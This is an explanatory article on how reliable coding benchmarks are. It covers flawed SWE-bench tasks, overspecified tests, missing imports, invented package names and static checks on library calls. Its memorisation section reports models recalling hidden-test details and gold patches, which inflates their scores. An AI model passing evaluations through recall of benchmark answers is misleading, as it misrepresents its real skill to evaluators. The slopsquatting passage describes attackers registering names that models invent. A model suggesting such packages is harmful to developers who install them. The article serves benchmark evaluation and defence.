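Brand and Denain (2025) had earlier estimated a much lower error rate, between 5% and 10%, in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI. They inspected 40 of the tasks that none of the top five submissions had solved and judged 14 (35%) invalid. Applying that rate to all the unsolved tasks gave about 6% of the benchmark, and extending it to tasks that only one or two submissions had solved gave 10%.

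The choice of tasks explains only part of the difference. At the same 35% rate, about 48 of OpenAI's 138 tasks would be flawed, or 10% of the benchmark, so the rest of the gap comes from how often reviewers judged a task flawed. Brand and Denain said they were deliberately strict. For example, they marked a task invalid because its issue mentioned negative hours while its tests also covered negative minutes. OpenAI may have found more flawed tasks because it had more people review each one, although a sample of 40 is small enough that the difference could be due to chance.

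In November 2026, Aggarwal and Hu used language models to review the whole Verified benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each read a task's specification and tests and rated how far the tests went beyond the specification. The researchers flagged a task only if both models rated it overspecified. They first tried the method on tasks that people had already classified, where it flagged 89% of the overspecified tasks and 4% of the sound ones. On the full benchmark, it flagged 117 tasks, or 23%.

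Correcting the 23% estimate for those two error rates barely changes it. If the rate of wrong flags were 10%, the top of its confidence interval, the estimate would fall to 17%, still slightly above OpenAI's floor. But the accuracy figures come from clear-cut cases, and the models probably do worse on borderline ones.

The 2024 screening discarded two thirds of the tasks but still missed many bad ones. Its annotators had to imagine a correct solution that the tests would reject. By 2026, reviewers could look at real attempts that had failed, and OpenAI says newer models have made such flaws much easier to find.

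### How much good code fails

The tests for a flagged task reject good code only if a model writes a correct fix that the test writers didn't anticipate. Aggarwal and Hu tried to measure how often this happens by loosening the tests and regrading old patches from the 30 best public submissions to Verified. On average, these submissions solved 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

Claude Opus 5.5 edited the tests of flagged tasks, with instructions to remove only checks on details that the specification left open. Each edited test suite had to fail on the unrepaired code and pass with the gold patch and every patch that had previously resolved the task. When the researchers reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests written for the issue, 1,331 (61%) now passed.

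Loosening a test lets more patches pass even if the original was fair, so the researchers ran a comparison. They made the model loosen the tests on 79 tasks that neither reviewer had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches then passed. Most of those came from five tasks. In four of the five, the patches that the researchers inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one, so the loosened tests accepted bad code. Some of the 1,331 patches are probably bad for the same reason. When the model could decline to edit, it left the tests for all 79 tasks unchanged, but the same model had already served as one of the reviewers, which weakens this evidence.

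If all 1,331 patches were correct, each submission would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, or up to 12 percentage points. The 30 submissions together passed about 11,200 tasks under the original tests. If the patches that passed were also all correct, the original tests rejected about 11% of the correct patches. The stricter tests in *SWE-ABS* lowered scores on the same benchmark, so wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted patches may partly cancel out in a published score.

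### Memorised names

Overspecified tests also reward models for having seen the answer. A model passes such a test if its fix is correct and also happens to match the unstated detail:

P(pass) = P(correct) × P(match, given that the fix is correct)

Remembering the original fix raises the second factor even if the model is no better at fixing bugs.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had considered almost impossible. One was django-14725, whose tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that isn't explicitly required by the task description. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added `edit_only` around version 4.1 or 4.2, decided to implement it, and noted that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. Hiding the tests made little difference because the release notes and the original code are public.

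OpenAI tested how widespread memorization was by having GPT-5 question three other models over 15 turns, using different prompts to draw out what they remembered. GPT-5.2 reproduced the gold patch for one task when given a fragment of its description. Gemini 3 Flash did so for another task when given only the task's identifier, and Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a code comment word for word.

Some of the 31 successes may not come from memory, since a model can also guess a name or infer it from nearby code. But the 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, so remembering their details could raise a model's score by about as much as the best published score rose in the six months before the audit, from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

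### The audits of SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks, seemed better protected against tests that rely on names the task doesn't state. Each task includes a problem description, a list of requirements and an interface that gives the names and signatures of new functions. An interface for pylint-4551 could have named `get_annotation`.

OpenAI also audited Pro and published the results in July 2026. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Investigator agents with access to the repository then examined each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of all tasks audited). In parallel, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI put the share of broken tasks at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation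 of Pro.

It sorted the faults into four categories: overly strict tests, underspecified prompts, misleading prompts, and low-coverage tests, which let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers and the agents disagreed most about low coverage. It was the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Both figures may well be too low, because the filter that selected tasks for deeper review relied partly on failed attempts, and an incomplete fix that passes the tests isn't recorded as a failure. The other 445 tasks didn't get the deeper review.

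The different audits of the two benchmarks count different things:

| Audit | Benchmark | What it counted | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain | Verified | Invalid tasks, extrapolated from 40 | 5–10% |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Verified | Serious flaws in 138 hard tasks | At least 16% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Verified | Overspecified tests | 23% |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Pro | All four categories | 27% (agents), 34% (engineers) |
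| Dan and colleagues | Pro | Unstated or contradicted requirement as the main fault | 21% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Pro | Overspecified tests | 35% |

Dan and colleagues, most of whom work at Scale AI, repaired or discarded 480 of the 731 tasks, but in 247 of those the main fault was in the grading software or the environment. The 21% in the table covers 141 tasks whose tests checked for something the description didn't state and 15 whose description contradicted the tests. Each task is listed under only one fault, so the true share may be higher.

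None of these figures is a false rejection rate, but Datacurve, a company with a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, published one in May 2026, reporting 25% false negatives and 8% false positives for Pro's tests. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and used a language model to decide whether each patch solved the problem. VentureBeat gives slightly different figures, saying the tests rejected 24% of correct patches and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. The sample is small, and the result comes from a competitor and depends on a model's judgment, but it suggests that Pro's tests rejected good code more often than they accepted bad code.

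### Changing the text

Someone who finds an overspecified task can add the missing detail to the instruction, loosen the tests or write a new task. Dan and colleagues changed the instruction. Their rule was that if the original fix adds a behaviour that a hidden test checks, the instruction must state the behaviour but not how the fix implements it. For the vuls task, they added that the function removes the `.app` ending.

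A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the original fix, then checked each repair by writing a solution from the new text alone. The repair went into the benchmark only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This is close to Aggarwal and Hu's thought experiment, but with one developer instead of several. In all, 23 engineers spent a total of 404 hours on 200 flagged tasks, or about two hours per task.

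A task description can also include too much detail. One instruction in the original Pro told the model to change a particular block of code in a particular function. The engineers replaced it with a requirement that an error from the encryption library surface as the application's own type of error. They discarded other tasks because the test checked how the original fix was written, and stating that would have given away the solution. They ended up with 642 tasks, of which Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4%.

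Very detailed instructions also change what a task measures, because a model that receives every name and signature has fewer design decisions to make. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) reproduces a Pro instruction with 6,008 characters and about 39 code symbols, and argues that developers don't write to experienced colleagues like that.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that leaderboards publish their audit results, the hidden requirements that their tests assume, and a second score on any cleaned-up subset of tasks. This wouldn't repair the tasks, but it would take less work than repairing them, and readers could see which failures to distrust.

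### Accepting more than one answer

Another approach is to leave the task description ambiguous and accept every reasonable reading. MBPP, an older set of short Python tasks, includes this one: "Write a function to convert the given binary number to its decimal equivalent." The binary number could be the integer `100` or the string `"100"`, and the answer could be `4` or `"4"`. The original assertions use integers for both, so a model could sensibly write `int(b, 2)`, which works only on strings, and fail.

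In *One-to-many testing for code generation from (just) natural language*, Uniyal, Singh and colleagues created MBUPP, which gives each task an average of four or five complete sets of assertions. A program passes if it satisfies every assertion in at least one set, so a function that returns a number for one input and a string for another still fails.

The researchers built the sets by having a model write many solutions, checking the ones that failed, and adding a new set of assertions wherever the code followed the description but used a different format. They then applied the same change to other tasks where it made sense. With the new assertions, GPT-4 Turbo solved 90% of tasks at least once in 25 attempts, up from 66%. Rewriting the descriptions as well raised this to 96%, though rewriting them alone had lowered it slightly, to 64%. Most of the original failures on this measure were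 therefore due to the answer's format rather than the programming.

The GPT-4 models are long out of date, but the method still works well for small functions. A tester could handle the return type of `summarise` in one line, because `list(dict(result).items())` turns a Series, a dictionary or a list of pairs into the same ordered list. The test can then compare totals whichever type the function returned. The tester can leave the two spellings of Ann's address out of the file, so they need no code.

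For a change to a large repository, nobody can list all the acceptable answers in advance. Snorkel AI uses an agent that follows instructions from experts and writes tests to fit each submitted solution. This allows for unexpected designs, but two submissions may be graded with different tests, so the grading loses some of the repeatability that makes tests attractive.

For MBUPP, Uniyal and colleagues also deleted requirements from MBPP's descriptions that its assertions never check, such as "using regex" (a regular expression, or text pattern). The descriptions and tests then agree, but only because the requirement to use a particular method is gone. Someone who wanted a regular expression would need to add a check for it instead. The researchers' companion set, MBOPP, instead adds the exact output format to each description and grades with the original assertions only.

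### Writing new tasks

After its second audit, OpenAI called for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models. One example is DeepSWE, which Epoch AI describes as 113 tasks written from scratch, with hand-written graders that check observable behaviour rather than a particular implementation. In the Datacurve comparison, those graders rejected 1.1% of correct patches and accepted 0.3% of wrong ones.

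New tasks can still have incomplete descriptions. *TestJack* (2026) used new tests to find gaps in 29 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks. In each of the 29, the reference solution meets at least one requirement that the prompt doesn't state and that most models with passing attempts skip. One such requirement concerned two log displays with automatic scrolling turned off. The official tests checked the displays' starting state only with scrolling turned on, where both readings of the prompt give the same result, and every audited attempt passed.

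The gaps in DeepSWE's task descriptions don't necessarily make its current graders reject good code. But if someone later strengthens the tests by comparing more of each program's behaviour with the reference solution, the new tests could enforce requirements that the descriptions don't state.

The main drawback of custom tasks is the work they take. OpenAI says privately written, expert-graded evaluations are resource-intensive. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), which uses private code licensed from companies, has only ten tasks.

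### Conventions and guesses

Working programmers rarely receive a complete specification, and learning a codebase's conventions is part of their job. Specific Labs built Real-SWE around that skill, since each company has its own rules and ways of writing code. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) likewise lists inferring what the user wants and respecting unstated constraints among the things models still do badly. One could argue that a test of an unstated detail measures something useful, and that the audits are too lenient on models. Brand and Denain acknowledged that giving more weight to repository conventions could lower their estimate to about 5%.

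The argument works when existing code in the repository determines the detail. If every similar function in a project raises the same type of error, a new one should too, and a test can fairly require it because the model received the repository along with the text. Aggarwal and Hu score such tests as acceptable, but their reviewing models couldn't see the repository, so the 23% and 35% may include some details that existing code would have determined.

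In most of the examples above, a model could not have inferred the tested detail from the existing code. The function `get_annotation` did not exist until the original fix created it, and the scikit-learn developers chose the wording of their warning later. In django-16667, the existing convention supports the rejected answer, because the widget already returned the submitted values for other invalid dates. OpenAI gave its investigator agents access to the Pro repositories so that they could distinguish details settled by nearby code from details a model can only guess, and the review still found 200 broken tasks.

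A wrong guess also has worse consequences on a benchmark than at work. A colleague reviewing the pylint fix could ask for a different function name, and the developer could change it in a minute. On the benchmark, the whole patch fails the hidden test and is graded the same as a patch that does nothing.

The same principle applies to `summarise`. If all the company's other reporting functions return dictionaries, the model can infer from them that `summarise` should too, and a test may reasonably require it. If some return dictionaries and others return Series, the model has to guess, and whether it passes a test that accepts only one type depends on that guess.

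## Missing imports and packages that do not exist

A tool can find the missing `hashlib` import in `summarise` without running the code or reading the task description. People disagree about how graders should treat the fault, because one line fixes it and some benchmarks add that line before grading.

### How Python finds a name

A name in Python is a label for a value. An assignment such as `df = ...` *binds* a name, meaning it attaches the label to a value. Function definitions, parameters and imports also bind names. `import hashlib` finds the `hashlib` module, runs its code if nothing has loaded it yet, and binds the name `hashlib` to it. The form of the import determines which name it binds. `import pandas as pd` binds `pd` but not `pandas`, and `from hashlib import sha256` binds `sha256` but not `hashlib`.

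Each binding belongs to a *scope*, the region of the program where the name is visible. When code reads a name, Python searches the function containing the code, then any functions around that one, then the top level of the file, and finally the built-in names such as `len`. If none of them binds the name, Python raises a `NameError`.

A static check can carry out the same search on the source code:

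1. Parse the code into a syntax tree, a structured representation of its statements and expressions.
2. List the names that each scope binds.
3. For every place where the code reads a name, search that scope, the scopes around it and the built-ins.
4. Report each name that the search doesn't find.

For `summarise`, the lists look like this:

| Scope | Names it binds | Names it reads |
|---|---|---|
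| Top level of the file | `pd`, `summarise` | none |
| Function `summarise` | `path`, `df`, `totals` | `pd`, `path`, `df`, `totals` |
| Lambda | `e` | `e`, `hashlib` |

The search finds everything except `hashlib`. It ignores `sort_value`, because a word after a dot is an attribute of an object, and Python doesn't look for attributes in scopes.

### When the error appears

Python doesn't look for `hashlib` until the lambda runs, so the file loads without an error. Calling `summarise` on a file with one order then stops the program with the message `name 'hashlib' is not defined`. The program never reaches `sort_value`, so the test report mentions only one of the two faults that would crash the program. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Fixing Function-Level Code Generation Errors for Foundation Large Language Models*, ran into this problem when they classified 12,837 errors by 14 models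 on HumanEval. To find later errors, they corrected the reported one by hand and reran the program, repeating this until it passed.

Suppose someone corrects `sort_value` but leaves the import out. If the test file has a header row and no orders, there are no emails to hash, so pandas never calls the lambda. The function returns an empty result, and a test that expects an empty result passes. A line-coverage tool would still mark the lambda's line as run, because Python runs that line to create the lambda. The static check reports the missing import whatever the test file contains.

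Running the code catches a faulty import statement more easily than a missing one. Python executes an import at the top of a file as soon as it loads the file, so importing a non-existent module fails before any test can call a function. A missing import causes an error only when Python runs a line that uses the missing name, so a test needs an input that reaches that line.

### Where the static check errs

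A star import, such as `from hashlib import *`, binds every name the module exports. The checker can't determine those names without reading the module. If it treats any unknown name as coming from the star import, it will pass `summarise` with that import at the top. The program would still crash, because the import binds `sha256` and the other functions but not `hashlib` itself.

Conditional imports cause a similar problem. If the file contains `import hashlib` inside an `if`, the simple check counts the name as bound, even though the program fails whenever the condition is false. A stricter check could require a binding on every path, but it would reject correct programs that use the module only under the same condition.

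A name that looks missing may also come from outside the model's answer. In a notebook, an earlier cell may have imported the module. Some HumanEval prompts begin with `from typing import List`, and the harness (the software that runs the tests) joins the prompt to the model's code. A checker that reads only the model's code will report `List` as undefined, so it has to read all the code that will run.

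The search misses import statements with the wrong path because it treats the imported name as bound whether or not the module exists. To catch these, a grader needs a second check that compares each import with the installed software. *No More Import Errors* (Kitsios, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build a list of valid imports for Python. The paper's tool collects the built-in and installed modules, searches their subdirectories for submodules, and then reads each module's initialisation file. If that file defines `__all__`, a list of exported names, the tool uses it. Otherwise it takes all the public names defined at the top level. For a popular project, the result is on the order of 100,000 valid import statements.

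The comparison would reject `from django.db.migrations import serialize`, which one model began to write, because that module contains no `serialize`. But the tool can miss modules written in C and names that a module creates while it runs, so a grader that treated the list as complete would sometimes fail a correct import.

The result also depends on what the grader has installed. In one test for the SymPy mathematics library, a model wrote `import numpy as np`. NumPy is a real package and the statement is correct Python, but SymPy's test environment doesn't include NumPy, so the test crashed. Whether the crash should count against the model depends on whether the model had access to information about what was installed.

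### Should a missing import fail the program?

In *DOMAINEVAL*, Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2024) call an omitted import "a tolerable flaw" that could distort the results. Their benchmark has 2,454 tasks made from functions in GitHub repositories, and each prompt includes the import statements that the function may use. If a model's answer leaves them out, the harness adds them before running the tests.

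There is a reasonable case for passing code that omits its imports. An editor can often add them automatically, and a researcher who wants to know whether a model can write a cryptographic algorithm learns little from a missing import. In this benchmark, the omission doesn't show that the model chose the wrong library either, since the prompt lists the imports. However, the prompt also requires the model to copy the given code "with no omission" and to return a complete function with its context and imports. The harness therefore passes answers that violate the prompt's instructions.

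Wen and colleagues built a more general repair tool, LlmFix. When a program stops with a `NameError`, LlmFix extracts the missing name from the message, looks it up in a small database of commonly used modules and their contents, and adds the import. In their example, a function that uses `hashlib` without importing it passes all its tests once the import is added. The method works well when the missing name is a module's own name, but it has to guess when the name could come from several places. For example, a bare `sqrt` could come from `math`, `cmath` or `numpy`.

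LlmFix also corrects indentation and removes unfinished functions from the end of the output. Wen and colleagues switched off each repair in turn, which shows how much of the score comes from the imports. These are average HumanEval pass rates for four of the 14 models:

| Model | No repair | All repairs except imports | All repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 58.1% | 62.8% | 72.6% |
| Phind-CodeLlama-34B | 63.3% | 66.2% | 71.4% |
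| WizardCoder-Python-13B | 52.1% | 54.3% | 55.9% |
| Phi-1.5 | 27.1% | 31.1% | 40.4% |

The import repair adds almost ten points to GPT-3.5-turbo's score and less than two to WizardCoder's. It also changes the order at the top, moving GPT-3.5-turbo from 3.4 points behind Phind's model to 1.2 points ahead, although a gap of 1.2 is within the variation between runs. All these models are obsolete, but a harness that repairs imports today could change a ranking in the same way. On MBPP, the study's other benchmark, the same repair added only 1.2 points to GPT-3.5-turbo's score.

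The pass rate without repair is the share of tasks for which the model's output works as delivered. The pass rate with repair also counts output that would work if somebody added the missing imports. About one in seven of GPT-3.5-turbo's passes with repair depended on those added imports. The repaired score might be more useful to a developer whose editor adds imports, but the unrepaired score is the relevant one for an agent that puts code into production without anyone looking at it.

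The people who would fail the program can point out that the user asked for working code and didn't get it. Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* that a single wrong dependency can stop an entire program from running. A program with a bad import may also have other errors. Kitsios and colleagues modified how two open models generate text so that the models could write only valid imports. This removed every import error, but on average only 14% of the affected tests then worked. The rest failed for other reasons, often a call to something that doesn't exist or a wrong assertion.

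That result doesn't contradict LlmFix's large gains. Leaving out the import for a correct `hashlib.sha256` call is a slip in otherwise sound code. But importing a class that doesn't exist probably reflects a misunderstanding of the library, and the next few lines are likely to depend on that misunderstanding.

The dispute still matters for agents that can run the code and read the error, because a model can fail to correct an import even after seeing the error. Kitsios and colleagues gave models the error message and allowed three attempts in total. About a quarter of the import errors in Python and about two thirds of those in Java remained. For one Django task, the model replaced an invalid import with a different invalid one, then wrote the second one again after seeing both errors.

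The task description often settles whether a missing import should count as a failure. If it asks for a complete file, or says to include the imports, leaving one out violates a requirement. If it asks for a function body to insert into a file with its own imports, the grader should supply that file and accept the omission. The description for `summarise` is less clear because it only says "write a function". But the program imports pandas itself, so it probably isn't a fragment for a file that already has its imports, and failing it seems right. When the description is unclear, a benchmark can run each program with and without the missing imports added and publish both pass rates.

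### How often imports go wrong

Majdoub and colleagues chose 100 GitHub projects that use LangChain, AutoGen or CrewAI because they expected models to make many import errors with these libraries. The libraries are used to build applications on language models, and their internal structure changes often. ChatGPT turned the projects' code into task descriptions, two of the researchers corrected these, and models including Mistral and DeepSeek wrote programs from them. Two annotators then checked every import against the documentation. They discussed the first 25 files and labelled the other 75 independently, with high agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect).

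They found an import-related error in 84 of the 100 files, and 228 errors in total:

| Error | Example | Share of errors | Files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong path | Importing `ChatOpenAI` from `langchain.chat_models` after it moved to `langchain_openai` | 40.8% | 81 |
| Missing import | Using AutoGen without `import autogen` | 34.6% | 54 |
| Invented item | Importing `OpenAIGym` from `openai` | 12.3% | 25 |
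| Outdated import | Using `import openai` where the current library expects its client class | 7.5% | 17 |
| Unused import | Importing `requests` and never using it | 4.8% | 9 |

The table includes unused imports, which don't stop a program and so wouldn't make a test fail. Leaving them out hardly changes the results, because 81 files had at least one wrong path. The undefined-name check would find the missing imports but none of the wrong paths, which were the most common error.

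These models mostly chose the right library but followed an outdated version of its layout. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 for a LangChain program that answers questions about a PDF, three of its import statements also didn't match the current version. Giving models the current documentation and checking their output reduced library errors by 38% for GPT-5 and 55% for Mistral on another 300 tasks. Majdoub and colleagues also report that more of the code was "correct", but they counted files that compiled and used the library properly, and didn't test whether the programs did the task.

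Kitsios and colleagues found much lower rates in established projects. They gave GPT-5.2 a bug report and the fix, and asked for a test that fails before the fix and passes after it. The model wrote an invalid import in 18 of 103 Java tasks (17%) and in 8 of 323 Python tasks (2.5%). The Java benchmark adds recent bugs every three months, while the Python one is older and may have appeared in the training data. That could explain the gap, and so could the difference in language.

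The 84% and 2.5% figures differ so much partly because the studies count different things. Kitsios and colleagues count imports of something that isn't in the environment, so their figures exclude forgotten imports. Their models also had a bug fix to copy from and worked on libraries that change more slowly. Neither figure is a general rate for model-written code.

Kitsios and colleagues cite a study by Chen, Ma and Jiang of the errors that eight agents encountered while working on real GitHub issues. Import errors were the most common kind, with 1,515 cases or 23% of the total, ahead of type errors with 992. The 23% is a share of errors, not tasks, and it includes import errors that an agent quickly corrected. However, all eight agents left some import errors in their final submissions.

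Shirafuji, Watanobe and colleagues (2023) found in *Exploring the Robustness of Large Language Models for Solving Programming Problems* that adding imports made no difference. They generated 100 programs for each of 40 beginners' problems and put imports at the front of each finished program. Codex solved 39.9% with or without the added imports, and a weaker model, CodeGen, solved 9.9% either way. They concluded that none of the programs had lacked an import it needed.

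The difference from Wen and colleagues' results probably comes from the task. The beginners' problems involve reading input, simple arithmetic and loops, and few need a library other than `math`. The models also wrote whole programs, starting at the top of the file, where imports normally go. A HumanEval prompt already contains the imports, the function's first line and its description, so the model starts writing below the place for imports. In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, the prompt imports two names from `typing`, and the model's single line of code uses `functools` without importing it.

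Shirafuji and colleagues also tried putting the imports into the prompt. Codex's solve rate fell to 35.9% with one import and to 31.0% with several, apparently because the imports led the model to use libraries that the problem didn't need. So a harness that supplies imports should add them after the model has finished writing the code.

### Looking up packages in a registry

Models also invent whole packages. A grader can check for these by looking up package names in a public registry such as PyPI, from which Python developers install packages, or npm, its JavaScript counterpart. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) describes the standard check. It extracts the first part of each imported name, drops modules that come with Python, and looks up the rest on PyPI. If PyPI returns a 404 ("not found") code, the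 check flags the package. For `summarise`, it would look up pandas and find it. It would skip `hashlib` even if the import were added, because `hashlib` comes with Python.

The simple version raises many false alarms, because the name in an import statement can differ from the package's name. For example, `import cv2` needs the package `opencv-python`, and `import yaml` needs `PyYAML`. In *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?*, Latendresse, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025) gave six models 112 Python questions from Stack Overflow. The models imported 87 different libraries, of which four were neither in PyPI nor part of Python. None of the four was invented. Three were names like `cv2`, and the fourth was a module inside a real package. The code was right, but a user might still get stuck, because only five of the 24 answers with such a name said what to install.

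A table that maps import names to package names removes most of these false alarms, if the grader applies it only to import statements. `import cv2` is correct, but `pip install cv2` makes pip fetch whatever package someone has published under that exact name.

Churilov (2026) used this rule in the largest recent measurement, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*. Churilov sent about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models, half about Python and half about JavaScript, and extracted the package names from the imports and installation commands in the answers. Each doubtful name was then looked up in the live registries by two methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. A package that someone published after the model had named it still counted as invented.

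| Model | Share of package mentions | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the worst rate per mention but the best rate in the other column. It declined or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts, and an empty response can't contain a false package. The rate per mention is the better guide to how often packages are false in the code a model does write.

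These figures come from version 4 of the paper, published in November 2026, and replace earlier ones of 4.6% to 6.1%. For every model, the largest correction involved import names like `cv2`, which the earlier versions had counted as invented packages. Churilov repeated a study by Spracklen and colleagues, who found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones in 2023 and 2024. The open model in the new study, DeepSeek V3.2, is no worse than the commercial ones. Newer models, whose rates may differ, have since replaced most of the five.

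The rate also depends on the questions. Invented packages made up 2% to 3% of package mentions in answers to Stack Overflow questions, and about 5% in answers to questions written by a language model. Hillah and colleagues found almost none in BigCodeBench, a benchmark of practical Python tasks, after allowing for import names. A grader will therefore rarely see an invented package in everyday code, but should expect some when testing obscure requests.

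### Why a registered name proves little

An invented package name is harmless if no package exists under it, because the installation fails. But anyone can publish a package on PyPI or npm without a review. An attacker can ask models for code, note which packages they invent, and publish malicious software under those names. A developer who follows a model's suggestion then installs it. This is called *slopsquatting*. An attacker can reach users of several models at once, because different models sometimes invent the same name. Churilov found 104 names that all five models had invented.

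Such registrations happen, but not often. Of the 2,282 invented names in the study, 25 had been registered about six months later, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Churilov's list of the names shared by all five models was public by accident during that time, which allowed a test of whether publication attracts attackers. Publication made no visible difference, as about 1% of both the published and unpublished names were registered, but the study was too small to detect an increase unless the rate rose to about 10%. The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had previously removed for containing malware.

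Once somebody publishes the package, the lookup succeeds and the standard check passes the program. Some detectors therefore also examine the package's record. Hillah and colleagues flag packages that are new and list no author. This rule added ten warnings about two packages in their 1,734 programs. They don't say that either package is malicious, and both may be legitimate new projects.

*Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) reports that half of the 179 flags its detector raised were for names already on PyPI. However, the study used mainly a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and about a third of its 300 prompts were meant to provoke invented names. For names that exist on PyPI, a flag is only a classifier's judgment, based mostly on how many maintainers the package lists and whether it links to GitHub. The most common of these names was `pil`, with 36 flags. Programs import the image library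 Pillow as `PIL`, so some of the flagged programs may have been correct. The detector had a table of import names that included Pillow, but it checked the table only when PyPI had no entry for a name, and PyPI has a separate entry called `pil`.

An import name can also match the wrong package when no attacker is involved. Programs import the machine-learning library scikit-learn as `sklearn`, but Latendresse and colleagues found that PyPI lists `sklearn` as a separate, deprecated package. A lookup for `sklearn` therefore succeeds without checking for the library that the program needs.

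A grader can avoid most of these problems by running every program in an environment with a preselected set of packages and never installing what the model suggests. For `summarise`, pandas and Python's standard library are enough. This setup can still reject good code. For example, a program that computes SHA-256 with the third-party package `cryptography` would follow the task description but crash on import. The task description should therefore list the installed packages.

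## Wrong library calls, and instructions to use or avoid a library

A program whose imports all work can still use a library wrongly. With `import hashlib` added, `summarise` runs as far as its last line and crashes there, because pandas has no method called `sort_value`. Library use can go wrong in three other ways too, and no single check finds all four:

| Fault | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
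| Non-existent call | `totals.sort_value(ascending=False)` | Python raises an `AttributeError` |
| Invalid argument | `totals.sort_values(descending=True)` | Python raises a `TypeError` |
| Valid call that means something else | `df.drop_duplicates()` | The program runs, and the totals may be wrong |
| Library that the task did not allow | Reading the file with `csv.DictReader` | The program runs, and the totals are right |

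The bare `drop_duplicates()` gave Ana a total of 65 instead of 30 earlier, and adding `subset="order_id"` corrects it. Knowing pandas, however well, isn't enough to find this fault, because the call is valid with or without the argument and only the task description shows which version is right.

### How a type checker finds a bad call

A *type* is a kind of value, such as a string, a number or a pandas table. A *type checker* is a static check that works out the type of each expression and reports operations that type doesn't support. Mypy and Pyright are widely used type checkers for Python.

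To check a library call, the tool needs a description of the library. This often comes from *type stubs*, files that list a library's functions, methods, parameters and return types but leave out the code that does the work. A much simplified stub for pandas might look like this:

```python
def read_csv(path: str) -> DataFrame: ...

class DataFrame:
    def groupby(self, by: str) -> DataFrameGroupBy: ...

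class DataFrameGroupBy:
    def __getitem__(self, column: str) -> SeriesGroupBy: ...

class SeriesGroupBy:
    def sum(self) -> Series: ...

class Series:
    def sort_values(self, *, ascending: bool = True) -> Series: ...
```

(`__getitem__` is the method behind square brackets.) The checker reaches `sort_value` in five steps:

1. `pd.read_csv(path)` returns a `DataFrame`, so `df` is a `DataFrame`.
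2. `df.groupby("email")` returns a `DataFrameGroupBy`.
3. Selecting `["amount"]` from that gives a `SeriesGroupBy`.
4. Its `sum()` method returns a `Series`, so `totals` is a `Series`.
5. `Series` has no `sort_value`, so the checker reports the line.

The method in `sort_values(descending=True)` exists, so the checker compares the call's arguments with the listed parameters and reports that there is no `descending`. It doesn't flag `drop_duplicates()`, because `subset` is optional.

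The inference fails if any type it depends on is missing. When a stub gives no return type, the checker falls back on `Any`, a type that permits every operation, and a misspelt method later in the chain goes unreported. The same happens if a function's table parameter has no declared type. The checker can also miss errors inside lambdas. If the stub declares only that `apply` takes some function, the `e` in `summarise`'s lambda has type `Any`, and `e.encod()` would pass.

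Pandas accepts `df.amount` as shorthand for `df["amount"]`. A type stub that allows for this by accepting any attribute name will also accept `df.sort_value`, a misspelling of the method `sort_values`, as though it were a column. A type checker can therefore report no errors even when the code calls a method that doesn't exist.

### What static tools find in model-written code

Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, measured how well static analysis tools work on three benchmarks whose tasks need libraries. DS-1000 covers seven data-science libraries, Odex covers 79 libraries and BigCodeBench covers 139. The programs came from older models: Claude 3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three small open models with two to eight billion parameters.

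The researchers tried four detectors. The first two, Mypy and Pyright, used automatically generated stubs. The third was a grammar, a set of rules for which names may follow a prefix such as `np.` and which arguments each function takes. A script built the grammar from the libraries' docstrings, the help text attached to each function. For the fourth, a baseline, they asked OpenAI's o3-mini whether each program would run.

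They report that static tools detected 16% to 70% of all errors and 14% to 85% of library hallucinations, depending on the model and the benchmark. The upper figure for all errors is a little low, since their detailed results show Pyright finding 82% of the errors in GPT-4's Odex programs. The share of library hallucinations that each detector flagged varied widely across the six models:

| Detector | DS-1000 | Odex | BigCodeBench |
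|---|---|---|---|
| Pyright | 39–85% | 26–71% | 14–44% |
| Mypy | 26–53% | 12–70% | 3–10% |
| Docstring grammar | 13–20% | 8–18% | 6–19% |
| o3-mini | 26–78% | 2–34% | 14–50% |

Pyright did best on the DS-1000 programs written by the three larger models, where it flagged at least 75% of the hallucinations. On the same benchmark, o3-mini caught 78% of the hallucinations by Gemma2 2B, the smallest model, but less than 30% of those by the larger models.

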